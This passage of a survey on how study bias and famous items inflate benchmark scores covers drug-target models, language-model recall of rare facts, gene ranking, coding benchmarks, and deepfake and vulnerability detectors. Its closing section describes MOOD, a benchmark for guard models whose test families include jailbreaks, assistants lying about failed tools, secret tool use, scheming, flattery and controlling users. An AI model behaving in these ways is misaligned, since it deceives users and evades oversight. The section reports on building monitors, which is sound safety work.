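|---|---|---|---|---|
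| A | 100 | 0.9 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| B | 50 | 0.1 | 0 of 45 | 5 of 5 |

DeepPurpose's most confident false positives included proteins with high degree ratios, and its false negatives came from proteins with low ratios. The developer should therefore plot each kind of error twice, once against the number of records and once against the degree ratio.

A model can make more errors on obscure proteins without using a shortcut, because it had fewer examples to learn from and some of its apparent false positives may be true binders that nobody has tested. Any model that sensibly uses differences in binding rates will also make somewhat more false positives on proteins that bind often. A steep rise in false positives is suspicious mainly when the model hardly distinguishes between drugs for the same protein, so the plot should come with an AUROC calculated within each protein.

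The 2025 review *Drug-Target Interaction/Affinity Prediction* describes a harsher test called label reversal. Each ligand has one label throughout the training data and the opposite label throughout the test data, so a model that repeats a ligand's past label will score below chance. But the test also penalises reasonable use of past results, so a poor score is weak evidence about accuracy in ordinary use.

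### Newer interaction models

Five years after the AI-Bind preprint, many developers still don't run tests that could reveal the shortcut. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning-Based Drug-Target Binding Affinity Prediction* (2026) reports that most recent models of binding strength have results only for random splits. Of the representative methods it reviews, three have reported results for new drugs or proteins. The concordance index of one, AttentionMGT-DTA, fell from 0.891 to 0.613 when both the drug and the protein were new. The index is the share of pairs the model puts in the right order, so 0.5 is chance.

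Developers who test on new molecules may hold out only drugs or only proteins in each test. *Drug-Target Interaction Prediction via Hierarchical Sequential Cross-Attention* (2026) tests its new model once on drugs absent from the training data and once on proteins absent from it. In AI-Bind's experiments, the baseline reached 0.77 even when the protein was new but the drug was not, so a good score on either test could come largely from the training records of the molecule that isn't new.

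*MIRAGE* provides the most direct recent evidence, although it tests how much a model gains from recognising a protein or its family rather than from counting records. On a random split, a model given only the protein's composition reached a correlation of 0.637 with measured binding strength, compared with 0.740 for the full model, which used both protein and ligand. On protein families absent from training, the full model fell to 0.456, below the 0.503 of a model that used only the ligand, so the protein features that had helped on familiar families made predictions worse on new ones.

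But the full model had clearly learned more than the family average, which reached only 0.56 on the random split. *MIRAGE* therefore uses the baseline to judge what a score can prove, without treating it as a ceiling on performance. If another model scored 0.59 on the same benchmark, that score alone would not show that the model had learned the physics of binding.

Other researchers study how the models reach their predictions. *ISAAC* (2026) argues that sequence-based benchmarks allow shortcuts, and audits three interaction models for this reason. Vefghi, Rahmati and Akbari (2026), in *Where Black-box Drug-Target Interaction Prediction Models Look*, use several methods to trace which inputs affect the predictions of BridgeDPI, another interaction model. They found that the model sometimes responded to artefacts such as the padding added to short sequences.

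Such methods can catch errors of that kind, but they can't easily show whether a prediction rests on chemistry or on popularity. One dataset that Vefghi and colleagues used has 1,459 records for a single protein, and about 91% of the proteins in its test set also occur in training. If a model responds strongly to part of that protein's sequence, it may have located the binding site, or it may be using that part to identify the protein. Vefghi and colleagues warn that explanations on this dataset may reflect proteins that appear with many different drugs in the training data.

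## Testing language models on famous and obscure items

Study bias affects both a language model's training text and the benchmarks used to test it. People have written much more about famous people, genes and software projects than about obscure ones, so the training text contains much more about the famous ones. Benchmark builders also take many of their questions from material about the famous ones.

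Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022) measured both effects for an earlier generation of models. They counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in TriviaQA, a popular set of general-knowledge questions. Models were more accurate on questions with more relevant documents, and many of the questions were about facts with between 100 and 100,000 such documents. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (*When Not to Trust Language Models*, 2022) likewise found that well-known subjects often dominate existing question sets.

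### How often a fact appears in the training text

Kandpal and colleagues counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main subject of the question and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, the document had to mention Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts are rough, since in a manual check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

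Several checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, while the models did worst on them. The models also did better on rare facts than on common ones when the researchers gave them the paragraph containing the answer.

The most direct check was to change the training text. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a public web corpus, then trained a second copy without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Removing these documents cut the corpus by about 30%. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both models did poorly on questions that had originally had few. The second model was also trained for fewer steps, which made it slightly worse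 in general and may explain a small part of the drop.

These experiments suggest that an attention measure for language models should count mentions of the fact, not just its subject, so that an obscure detail about a famous person is classed as obscure. When the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

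Most developers don't disclose their training text, but a public corpus may be an acceptable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that the counts of relevant documents had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The substitute may work less well for newer models whose developers filter the text heavily or repeat selected sources.

Mallen and colleagues used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Their benchmark, PopQA, contains 14,000 questions about randomly sampled facts from Wikidata, a public database, so it includes many little-known subjects. A version of GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of those about the 4,000 least popular subjects. Two much smaller models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, answered 15% and 16% of that group correctly. Increasing model size had mostly improved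 accuracy on popular subjects.

Popularity made little difference when the question asked which country something was in, probably because models can often guess the country from the name. A benchmark with many guessable questions can therefore hide a model's weakness on obscure subjects.

Kandpal and colleagues found more benefit from size, but the trend was still discouraging. They extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need over 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, a million times as many as a trillion-parameter model, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The extrapolation assumed that developers would keep building models in the same way. Newer models do much better on rare facts, though they are far smaller than that.

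### Rare facts in newer models

A model may get a rare fact wrong because its parameters don't contain it, or because they contain it but the model doesn't recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

A fact counted as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It counted as known if the model usually answered each of four questions correctly without that text. Two of the questions reversed the relation stated in the source. For instance, if an article stated where Oasis played its first concert, a reverse question asked which band played its first concert at that venue.

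The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The last row shows the reported gains from letting the model reason before it answers.

| | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Known without reasoning, among stored facts | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Known with reasoning, among stored facts | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

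Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that the model both stored and recalled without reasoning, which is about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. If the model had recalled stored rare facts as often as stored popular ones, the rare figure would have been 80%. Differences in storage therefore account for only about 4 points of the 24-point gap.

The definitions exaggerate the difference between storing and knowing. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two prompts that include the lead-up text, but counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. But the same rules apply to rare and popular facts, so they don't obviously explain why rare facts did worse on the second test.

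The sample is also easier for the models than a random sample of the world's facts would be. Every fact comes from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. The pipeline dropped a fact if a language model with web search judged its question ambiguous or gave several answers. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that the results may not hold elsewhere. A model may well lack facts about a gene that has only two papers and no Wikipedia article.

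Popularity also matters more for some models than for others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped a random set of Wikidata entities by the number of statements about each, then tested 200 entities from each of three groups. The least documented group made up 62% of the entities and the best documented only 5%. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 35% of the expected facts for the least documented group and 47% for the best documented, and the share of its statements that were correct rose from 37% to 48%. Popularity made almost no difference for Llama 4 Scout, but the model produced only about 9% of the expected facts in every group. Scores that low leave little room for a large gap, so similar scores across groups are a good sign only if the scores are high.

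Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested a different kind of obscurity. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data and looked for facts on which the pages disagreed. For example, some pages give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. They kept 1,094 questions for which they found independent support for both answers, and put them to 32 models that had no web access.

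The strongest model, Kimi K3, gave both answers for 52% of the questions and exactly one for 45%. It failed on 2%, giving neither answer or including a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had similar results. For every question, at least one of the 32 models gave a documented answer, but for 206 questions no model gave both.

As a rough measure of exposure, Pan and colleagues counted the pages in their own corpus that supported each answer. An increase of one standard deviation in pages supporting the less common answer was associated with a 15-point rise in the share of responses that gave both answers. More pages supporting the more common answer were associated with fewer outright failures, but also with more responses that gave only one answer. These are correlations, since the researchers could not see the models' training data.

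A benchmark that accepts only one answer per question would miss most of this. If its builder treated the more common answer as correct, a model that gave only that answer would get full marks. The two-answer benchmark still doesn't cover the most obscure facts, because the researchers required authoritative public support for both answers. Some of its questions, such as the one about Mother Teresa, concern obscure disagreements about very famous people.

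### When the model can look things up

Retrieval, in which a search system finds documents and adds them to the prompt, can reduce a model's dependence on its training text. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, a 2.7-billion-parameter model given one retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular subjects. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models worse because the retrieved text was misleading. The researchers got better results on PopQA by retrieving only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold.

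However, retrieval systems have trouble with rare subjects too. Many are dense retrievers, which turn the question and each document into lists of numbers and look for documents whose numbers are close to the question's. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes earlier evidence that dense retrievers did far worse than BM25, an old keyword method, on simple questions about entities, and worked mainly for common entities that had appeared in their training. *RPDR* (2026) gives the example of obscure people named John, for whom the retriever tends to match the common first name and return documents about other Johns.

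BM25 is less affected, but Kandpal and colleagues found that its performance still depended mildly on how many documents mentioned the fact. Retrievers can only find documents that exist, so even a perfect search system would return nothing useful for an unstudied gene.

A developer can find out which component is failing by testing the same items without retrieval, with the actual retriever, and with a paragraph known to contain the answer. The developer should break down each result by how well known the items are. If the model does well on obscure items when given the right paragraph but poorly with the actual retriever, the retriever is the problem. If it does poorly even with the right paragraph, better search will not help.

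Published leaderboards often don't allow a direct comparison of a model's answers with and without search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4 for answers from its parameters and 83.8 for answers with a search tool. These scores come from parts of the benchmark with different aims, so the 7.4-point difference doesn't measure how much search helps.

### Ranking candidate genes for patients

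Doctors who sequence the genome of a patient with a rare disease often find a long list of genes with unusual variants. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (Neeley, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the responsible gene. It used 1,353 solved cases, 1,063 from a clinical laboratory and the rest from two research programmes.

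For each patient, researchers built lists of 5, 25 and 50 genes. Each list contained the gene responsible for the disease and a random sample of the patient's other candidate genes, in shuffled order. Each model received the gene names and a description of the patient's symptoms, and ranked the genes. GPT-4 did best of the five models and put the right gene first in about 30% of cases. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time on a list of 50.

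Genes with more submissions in ClinVar, the public archive of variants, tended to get better ranks. Neeley and colleagues attribute this to these genes being covered more in the literature and probably in the models' training text. But part of the pattern may be justified, because a gene that causes many diagnosed cases will also have many submissions, and it is a reasonable guess when there is no other evidence. It becomes a problem when the model ranks such a gene first even though the symptoms fit an obscure candidate better.

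The wrong candidates in each list can help separate these explanations. If a famous gene unrelated to the patient's symptoms regularly ranks above an equally irrelevant obscure one, the model is responding to the name. A baseline that orders each list by number of ClinVar submissions and ignores the symptoms would show how well a ranking based on fame alone performs. It should count only submissions made before the patient's diagnosis.

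The choice of cases also adds bias, because all the patients had a diagnosis, and doctors can diagnose a disease more easily if somebody has already linked a gene to it. The models did worst on cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, whose patients had usually gone through extensive testing without success. Patients who still have no diagnosis may be even harder to diagnose, so the 30% is probably too optimistic for them.

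Neeley and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by splitting each list into random groups of five, having GPT-3.5 score the genes within each group, and averaging the scores over many random splits. This improved accuracy, especially on long lists. They say it also mitigates the preference for well-studied genes, but higher accuracy is weak evidence for that. Averaging over random groups removes much of the effect of a gene's position in the list, but it doesn't make up for a lack of training text about a gene. A better check would be to plot rank against ClinVar submissions again, with and without the splitting.

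*LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a later system from some of the same researchers, gives the language model curated information about each gene. An existing program first ranks a patient's genes. For the top 100, the prompt includes information on the associated diseases and their symptoms. The model reranks these genes ten times, and a voting method combines the ten rankings.

This system put the right gene first in about 78% of cases, compared with 12% to 15% for Claude models that worked from the prompt alone and about 50% for Exomiser, a widely used conventional tool. The Claude figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 30% because the candidate lists were different. Removing the curated symptoms from the prompt hurt performance almost as much as removing all the information about the diseases, including their names. Lee and colleagues point out that the name "Stormorken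 syndrome" is not very informative without a list of the syndrome's features, such as short stature and nosebleeds.

In the three groups of patients, the reranking demoted the right gene in 8% to 10% of the cases where the first program had ranked it first. The improvement is an average over all genes, and curated information can help only with genes that curators have written about. For a gene that nobody has linked to a disease, the model has to rely on its training text, which is unlikely to contain much about it either. Developers of such systems should therefore break down results by how much the curated database contained about each gene at the time.

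*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) asked six models for the genes and symptoms of 10,892 diseases in Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, instead of testing them on selected patients. It took this broader approach because a limited number of cases is unlikely to represent all rare diseases. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 named over 60% of the recorded gene associations, but all the models had trouble reproducing the symptoms precisely.

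The researchers put the models' symptom lists into LIRICAL, a conventional diagnosis program, and ran it on 8,000 patient records. Despite the missing symptoms, it ranked diseases nearly as well as with expert-curated lists. The models may have given related symptoms in place of the recorded ones. All six models are now old. The benchmark can only score recorded associations, so it doesn't cover diseases whose genes nobody has found.

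### Coding benchmarks from popular repositories

Software benchmarks have the same problem when their tasks come from well-known projects. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report or feature request and the project's code, then runs tests on the model's changes. It uses 12 popular open-source Python projects, partly because popular projects tend to be better maintained and to have better tests. This choice makes the tasks easier to score, but it also selects code that many people have copied, discussed and explained online.

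In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. The audit found that some of the problems were in models' training data. Developers can reduce this contamination by using bugs reported after a model's training ended. But new bugs from the same 12 projects would not remove the advantage of familiarity, because a model trained on thousands of pages about a project may have learned its structure and conventions even if the particular bug was not in its training data.

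That familiarity helps someone who works on one of these projects, but not a company with its own private code. *CoLoTa* (2025), a benchmark of commonsense reasoning about little-known entities, cites earlier work in which language models with advanced coding skills did considerably worse on tasks with infrequent labels. This result is consistent with a weakness on unfamiliar code, but rare tasks may be harder for other reasons.

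A tester can learn more by comparing old and new bugs in both popular and little-known projects. If the model scores lower on new bugs than on old ones only in the popular projects, memorised fixes are the likely cause. If it does worse on little-known projects regardless of a bug's age, it may be less familiar with them, or their code may be harder to work with. Matching the tasks by fix size and test quality would make harder code a less likely explanation.

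The number of projects limits what any of these comparisons can show, because bugs from one project, like variants from one gene, aren't fully independent. Adding a few bugs from each of twenty new projects would do more to fix this than adding a hundred from a project already in the benchmark.

### Separating memory from ease

A model may do better on famous items because it has memorised them or because they are easier. To tell these explanations apart, a tester can alter each famous item so that it should be equally difficult but has a different answer, for example by changing a condition in a well-known logic puzzle. The tester then does the same with similar obscure items, which the model is unlikely to have memorised.

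The following scores are invented:

| Items | Original | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 92 | 70 | 22 |
| Obscure | 74 | 72 | 2 |

The alteration costs 22 points on the famous items and 2 on the obscure ones, so the extra loss on famous items is

(92 − 70) − (74 − 72) = 20 points.

The obscure items serve as a control. Their small drop in score suggests that alteration alone makes an item only slightly harder, so the other 20 points lost on famous items probably reflect memory of the originals. If the altered obscure items had scored 54, they would have lost 20 points, and alteration could have caused nearly all of the loss on famous items. A study that alters only famous items can't distinguish between these outcomes. The same design works for safety tests that have become well known.

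The conclusion depends on the alteration making famous and obscure items harder by the same amount. This assumption is easiest to defend if the tester alters both in the same way, such as by changing one number, and has people solve the original and altered versions of each. People who don't know the famous items should find both versions of them about equally hard.

Recent results suggest that rewording alone usually does not hurt performance. For their questions with two documented answers, Pan and colleagues also wrote versions that described the subject without naming it. Mother Teresa, for example, became the Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize. Across eight leading models, the share of complete responses differed by 0.65 percentage points between the two forms (95% interval −1.05 to 2.31). Calderon and colleagues also found no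 significant difference between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and questions in more natural language.

Neither experiment rules out memorisation, because the correct answer stayed the same. A model that has memorised Mother Teresa's date of birth can use it in both versions. To test whether a model has memorised a puzzle, the tester has to change something the answer depends on. This isn't possible with a plain fact, since changing the fact makes it false. The tester can still compare the model's accuracy on facts that appear more or less often in the training data, or retrain a model without the relevant documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did.

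Reversing a question makes it harder. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions about stored facts, but only 74% of reversed ones. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models seem to have had the information but could not recall it without the list. A tester who reversed only questions about famous items might mistake this general difficulty for a sign of memorisation.

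*How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (Kim and Kang, 2021) tested how well BioBERT, an older and much smaller language model, finds disease names in text. After training on one standard dataset, BioBERT found 90.5% of the disease names in that dataset's test set but only 45.7% of mentions of "COVID-19", which was a new name at the time. Nearly two thirds of the names in the test set also occurred in the training data, which helps explain the 90.5% figure.

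When the researchers shortened "COVID-19" to "COVID", the share that BioBERT found rose to 85.8%. With another training set, it rose from 3.4% to 55.1%. The disease was equally new under either name, so much of the difficulty came from the name's unusual form. Tests that use invented names therefore need names of the same style for famous and obscure items. Language models also tended to misinterpret numerical codes for patients' symptoms, so Neeley and colleagues replaced the codes with words.

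The order of the options can also affect results. In the gene-ranking study, the rank of the correct gene depended on its position in the prompt, although the paper is inconsistent about whether a later position helped or hurt. A tester who compares a case with an altered version should shuffle the candidates in both and average over several orders. Otherwise, a change in position could look like an effect of the alteration.

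The difference between two losses is also noisy. With 100 separate items in each of the four cells, the 20-point extra loss in the example would have a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, or about 8 points with 400 items per cell. Using the same items in original and altered form usually reduces the margin, because differences in item difficulty partly cancel out.

Very high or low scores can distort the result further. If the score on obscure items had started at 10, like Llama 4 Scout's low scores on Wikidata entities, it could have fallen by at most 10 points, and the extra loss on famous items would have looked large regardless of its cause. The tester should therefore choose obscure items that the model can often solve, even though this makes them less typical. The four scores then help estimate the effect of memory, but the tester needs a separate, unselected sample to estimate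 how well the model does on obscure items in general.

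## Building a detector from known cases

A detector is a model that flags cases of a given kind, such as faked videos or exploitable flaws in software. Developers train it on known cases, but users mostly want it to find cases that nobody has caught yet. For example, companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences, and this matching works less well for dangerous sequences unlike those listed.

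Known cases can also show signs that someone has already identified them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. Such a model would do worst on undiagnosed patients.

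### Holding out whole families

The developer can estimate recall on new kinds of cases by sorting the known positives into families, leaving one family out of training, and testing on it. This is a grouped split applied to the positives. The families should differ in whatever is likely to change in the future. A family might be all the faked videos made by one generator program, or all the software flaws in one project.

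The developer leaves one family out, trains the detector on the other families and on harmless cases, then sets the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of new harmless cases, such as 1%. At that threshold, the developer measures recall on the left-out family and on new examples of the families used in training. Repeating this with each family left out in turn gives a recall for every family. The developer must not use the left-out family to choose the threshold or any other setting.

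Suppose recall is 95% on known families and 40% on unseen ones. If half of future cases belong to new families, overall recall will be

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of cases from known families and 40% of cases from new ones. If 80% of cases are new, its recall will be 51%. The share of new cases is hard to estimate, because the detector itself affects which cases people find. Out of 1,000 cases, half of them new, this detector catches 475 known and 200 new ones. A developer who looked only at the catches would conclude that 30% of cases were new and expect a recall of about 79%, when the actual recall is 67.5%. If the same catches go into the next training set, new families will be under-represented there as well.

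As with similar proteins, close relatives need to be left out of training together. *UniGADD* (2026), which presents a detector of faked images, reports results with one generator left out at a time and then with several left out at once. Even a strict version of this test probably gives an optimistic result, because it includes only known families.

### Faked images, video and audio

Training sets for detecting faked media often rely on a few generators and a few famous faces. Celeb-DF v2, a common source of training data, has 5,639 fake videos of 59 celebrities, or about 96 per person. A detector could learn the look of these faces or of one generator's output without learning much that applies to other fakes.

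*VIGIL* (2026) separates these possibilities with a five-level test. The easiest level uses the generators from the training data but new people. Later levels introduce related generators, then ones that work on different principles, and finally images from social media. Existing detectors fell further behind at the higher levels, so new generators seem to be a bigger problem than new faces. *μFlow* (2026) likewise reports that detectors trained on fakes from GANs, an older type of generator, do poorly on fakes from diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise.

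A detector's performance can vary widely between generators. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on real videos and on fakes from a single generator, Open-Sora. The classifier's inputs came from a general-purpose video model that had never been trained to spot fakes. On a benchmark of 31 generators, the classifier's average AUROC was 0.885. Its AUROC was 1.00 for Open-Sora and nearly as high for SEINE and Pyramid-Flow, but only 0.63 for Wan and 0.66 for Pika.

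The best specialised detector on the same benchmark averaged 0.898. Pagon and colleagues conclude that a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a detector has learned the signs of forgery. The comparison slightly favours their classifier, because they took its inputs from whichever layer of the video model gave the best test result.

They also offer a way to check whether a held-out generator is really new. In the space of the general-purpose representations, they compute

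Δ = *d*<sub>real</sub> − *d*<sub>fake</sub>,

where *d*<sub>real</sub> is the distance from the new generator's videos to the real training videos, and *d*<sub>fake</sub> is the distance to the nearest group of training fakes. A high Δ means that the new fakes resemble old ones. Across video, images and audio, this was the most consistent predictor of how easily the classifier caught a generator's output. A benchmark with dozens of generators may therefore contain only a few that differ much from the training data.

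A detector with high average recall across generators can also miss most of the fakes from one of them. When Pagon and colleagues trained a classifier on older faked speech and tested it on 84 newer English speech generators, its median recall was 93%, but it fell to 39% for one generator. The test contained no real speech, so it measured only recall, and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

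#### Fakes in circulation

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly faked in 2024, either on the social network X or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used largely by journalists. They tested three open-source detectors for each medium on this material and on the datasets from the detectors' original publications.

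The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the three open-source detectors in the first three columns. For the third column, the researchers retrained the detectors on 60% of the new collection and tested them on the rest.

| Medium | Original test data | Media from 2024 | After retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
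| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The paper's summary reports drops of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the figures in the table give only about 41% for video. These percentages understate the loss, because AUROCs this close to chance mean the open-source detectors had lost nearly all their ability to distinguish real from fake.

Much of the drop probably comes from changes in fakes over time. Two of the video detectors had 21.3% lower accuracy on videos that looked like the output of diffusion models, which had become common after the older training sets were made. After the detectors were retrained on a collection that included such videos, the gap shrank to 5.4%. A detector trained on a perfectly balanced sample of fakes from 2020 would still have had this problem.

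The collection is also unusually hard. People often sent files to TrueMedia.org because they could not tell whether the files were real, so obvious fakes and obviously genuine recordings are probably under-represented. Chameleon, a test set of images that deceive people, is skewed in the same way. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites evidence that the accuracy of leading detectors falls toward chance on it. Such collections are useful for testing a tool meant for doubtful cases, but a detector's accuracy on them is lower than its accuracy on everything posted online.

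Label errors can explain little of the drop. When the head of the labelling team rechecked a tenth of the data, labellers disagreed about real versus fake for at most 2.1% of files. But when sources could not settle whether an audio recording was fake, the team labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. As Chandra and colleagues acknowledge, this probably makes commercial audio detectors look more accurate than they are.

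Audio detectors retrained on material from many countries were still 7.2% less accurate on other languages than on English, the best-covered language. Most earlier audio datasets contain only English or at most two languages, and English still makes up most of the new collection.

### Software flaws

Developers of flaw detectors usually start from public catalogues of security flaws. For each flaw, they find the change that fixed it, label the old version of every function in that change as vulnerable, and label the other functions as harmless. Functions with unreported flaws are therefore labelled as harmless too.

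*DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used this method to collect 18,945 vulnerable functions from 7,514 fixes in 797 C and C++ projects. The ten projects with the most fixes supplied 45% of them, and the Linux kernel alone 19%. Earlier datasets were often narrower. In the one used by *LineVD* (2022), the Chromium browser accounted for 30% of the vulnerable samples.

Chen and colleagues merged their data with five older datasets and held out 95 randomly chosen projects. The table shows results for CodeT5 Small, a language model pre-trained on code, on an ordinary random split and on the held-out projects. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Class weights make missed flaws count more in training.

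| Test | Class weights | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | No | 42.2% | 48.4% | 3.9% | 45.1% |
| Unseen projects | No | 7.2% | 13.4% | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| Random split | Yes | 61.3% | 39.8% | 8.0% | 48.3% |
| Unseen projects | Yes | 17.5% | 17.0% | 3.2% | 17.2% |

Without class weights, F1 fell by nearly four fifths, partly for reasons that have little to do with the detector's ability. The published rates imply that about 3.6% of functions in the unseen projects were labelled vulnerable, compared with 7.9% in the random split. This lower rate reduces precision, but adjusting for it raises the 9.4% only to about 11%. The model also flagged less code of every kind in the unseen projects. Comparing the first and last rows is fairer because their false-alarm rates are similar. In those rows, recall is 42% on the random split and 17% on unseen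 projects.

More varied data helped somewhat. Adding *DiverseVul*, with its 295 new projects, to the older datasets improved F1 on unseen projects for ten of eleven models. It did little for the best models on the random split, so a developer who looked only at that split might have decided not to collect the extra projects. But giving every project equal weight in training lowered F1 on unseen projects for all three models that Chen and colleagues tried. Equal weighting should have helped if the dominance of Linux and a few other projects were the main cause of the poor scores. The result is not conclusive, though, because equal weighting trains the model repeatedly on the few examples from small projects.

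Other studies found smaller drops. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022), F1 was 0.11 lower on average, and at most 0.32 lower, when test projects were absent from training. *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) reports that the language model UniXcoder fell from 86.3% to 76.7%, while DeepDFA, which analyses how values move through a program, fell only from 70.5% to 68.6%. DeepDFA may depend less on a project's naming habits, which *LineVD* suggests are one reason detectors do better on familiar projects.

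*LineVD* found only slightly lower scores on held-out projects, but it reported these results for the ten projects with the most flaws. The 95 projects in the other test were chosen at random, so most were probably much less studied. This could mean that obscure projects are harder for detectors than famous ones, but the studies also differ in their models and datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

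#### Wrong labels and duplicates

A fix often changes functions that had no flaw. Chen and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that only 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable in *DiverseVul* had the recorded flaw. For BigVul, an older dataset, the figure was 25%, based on only about 32 functions. High scores on BigVul are therefore hard to interpret, because a model can get them by predicting which functions developers tend to change.

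A rough calculation shows how wrong labels affect recall. If a share *a* of the recorded flaws is real, and the detector flags mislabelled functions at its usual false-alarm rate *f*, then

measured recall = *a* × true recall + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

With *a* = 0.6, the measured recalls of 42% and 17% correspond to true recalls of about 68% and 27%. Wrong labels made both figures too low but did not create the gap. If the labels were worse in the unseen projects, with *a* = 0.36 as in a sample from three of the older datasets, true recall there would be about 43% rather than 27%. Label errors could then explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

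Duplicates instead inflate scores on familiar data, as in type 1 circularity. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) found in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* that 54% of the entries in CVEfixes, a widely used dataset, were exact repeats of other entries. They also built BenchVul, a manually checked test with 50 vulnerable functions and their corrected versions for each of 25 dangerous types of flaw. UniXcoder trained on BigVul scored 0.776 on BigVul's own test data but 0.519 on BenchVul, which is close to guessing. When it was trained on CVEfixes, its score fell from 0.713 on that dataset's test data to 0.607 on BenchVul.

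BenchVul draws on the same seven public datasets that the researchers used for training, so it may include projects from the training data even though the functions differ. These drops therefore do not measure the effect of unseen projects. More likely causes are duplicates, wrong labels and a different mix of flaws. In the seven datasets combined, the most common of the 25 flaw types was 166 times as frequent as the rarest.

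A model trained on TitanVul, a cleaned dataset from the same researchers, scored 0.584 on its own test data but 0.767 on BenchVul. Adding artificial examples of rare flaws raised its BenchVul score to 0.874. Cleaner training data probably explains much of this performance, but Li and colleagues used the same system to generate examples that filled gaps in BenchVul. The model may have gained partly from learning the style of generated code. Holding out every example from that system would show how much.

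*Data and Context Matter* (2025) also reports a drop of only 4–6% on unseen datasets, compared with drops of more than 40% in an earlier benchmark. It attributes the smaller drop to cleaner, more diverse data and longer code excerpts.

Familiarity with a project does not guarantee accurate detection. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested eight language models and 15 fine-tuned versions on 834 manually curated samples from the Linux kernel, the most heavily represented project in *DiverseVul*. The best detection score was 52.1%, about two points above chance. Fine-tuning mainly changed how readily a model called code vulnerable and did not make it better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1, which is now old, and the test asked only for a verdict on given code, so the result is weak evidence about newer systems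 that can explore and run a whole program.

### Guard models

A guard model reads the inputs or outputs of a language model and flags harmful ones. Developers train commercial guard models on large collections of known failures, so outsiders struggle to find a failure that is certainly new to these models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD, has 85,164 training conversations and seven test families that the training data leaves out.

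One family contains jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. In another, an assistant lies about a failed tool, and in a third, it uses a tool secretly. The rest cover insecure code, scheming (reasoning that reveals a hidden harmful aim), extreme flattery, and attempts to control the user. To check for leakage, a language model searched samples of the training data for each family's defining property. It usually found the property in about 1% of conversations or fewer, and many of those matches were mistakes. The exceptions included attempts to control the user, at 7.8%. The guard model also caught this family most often.

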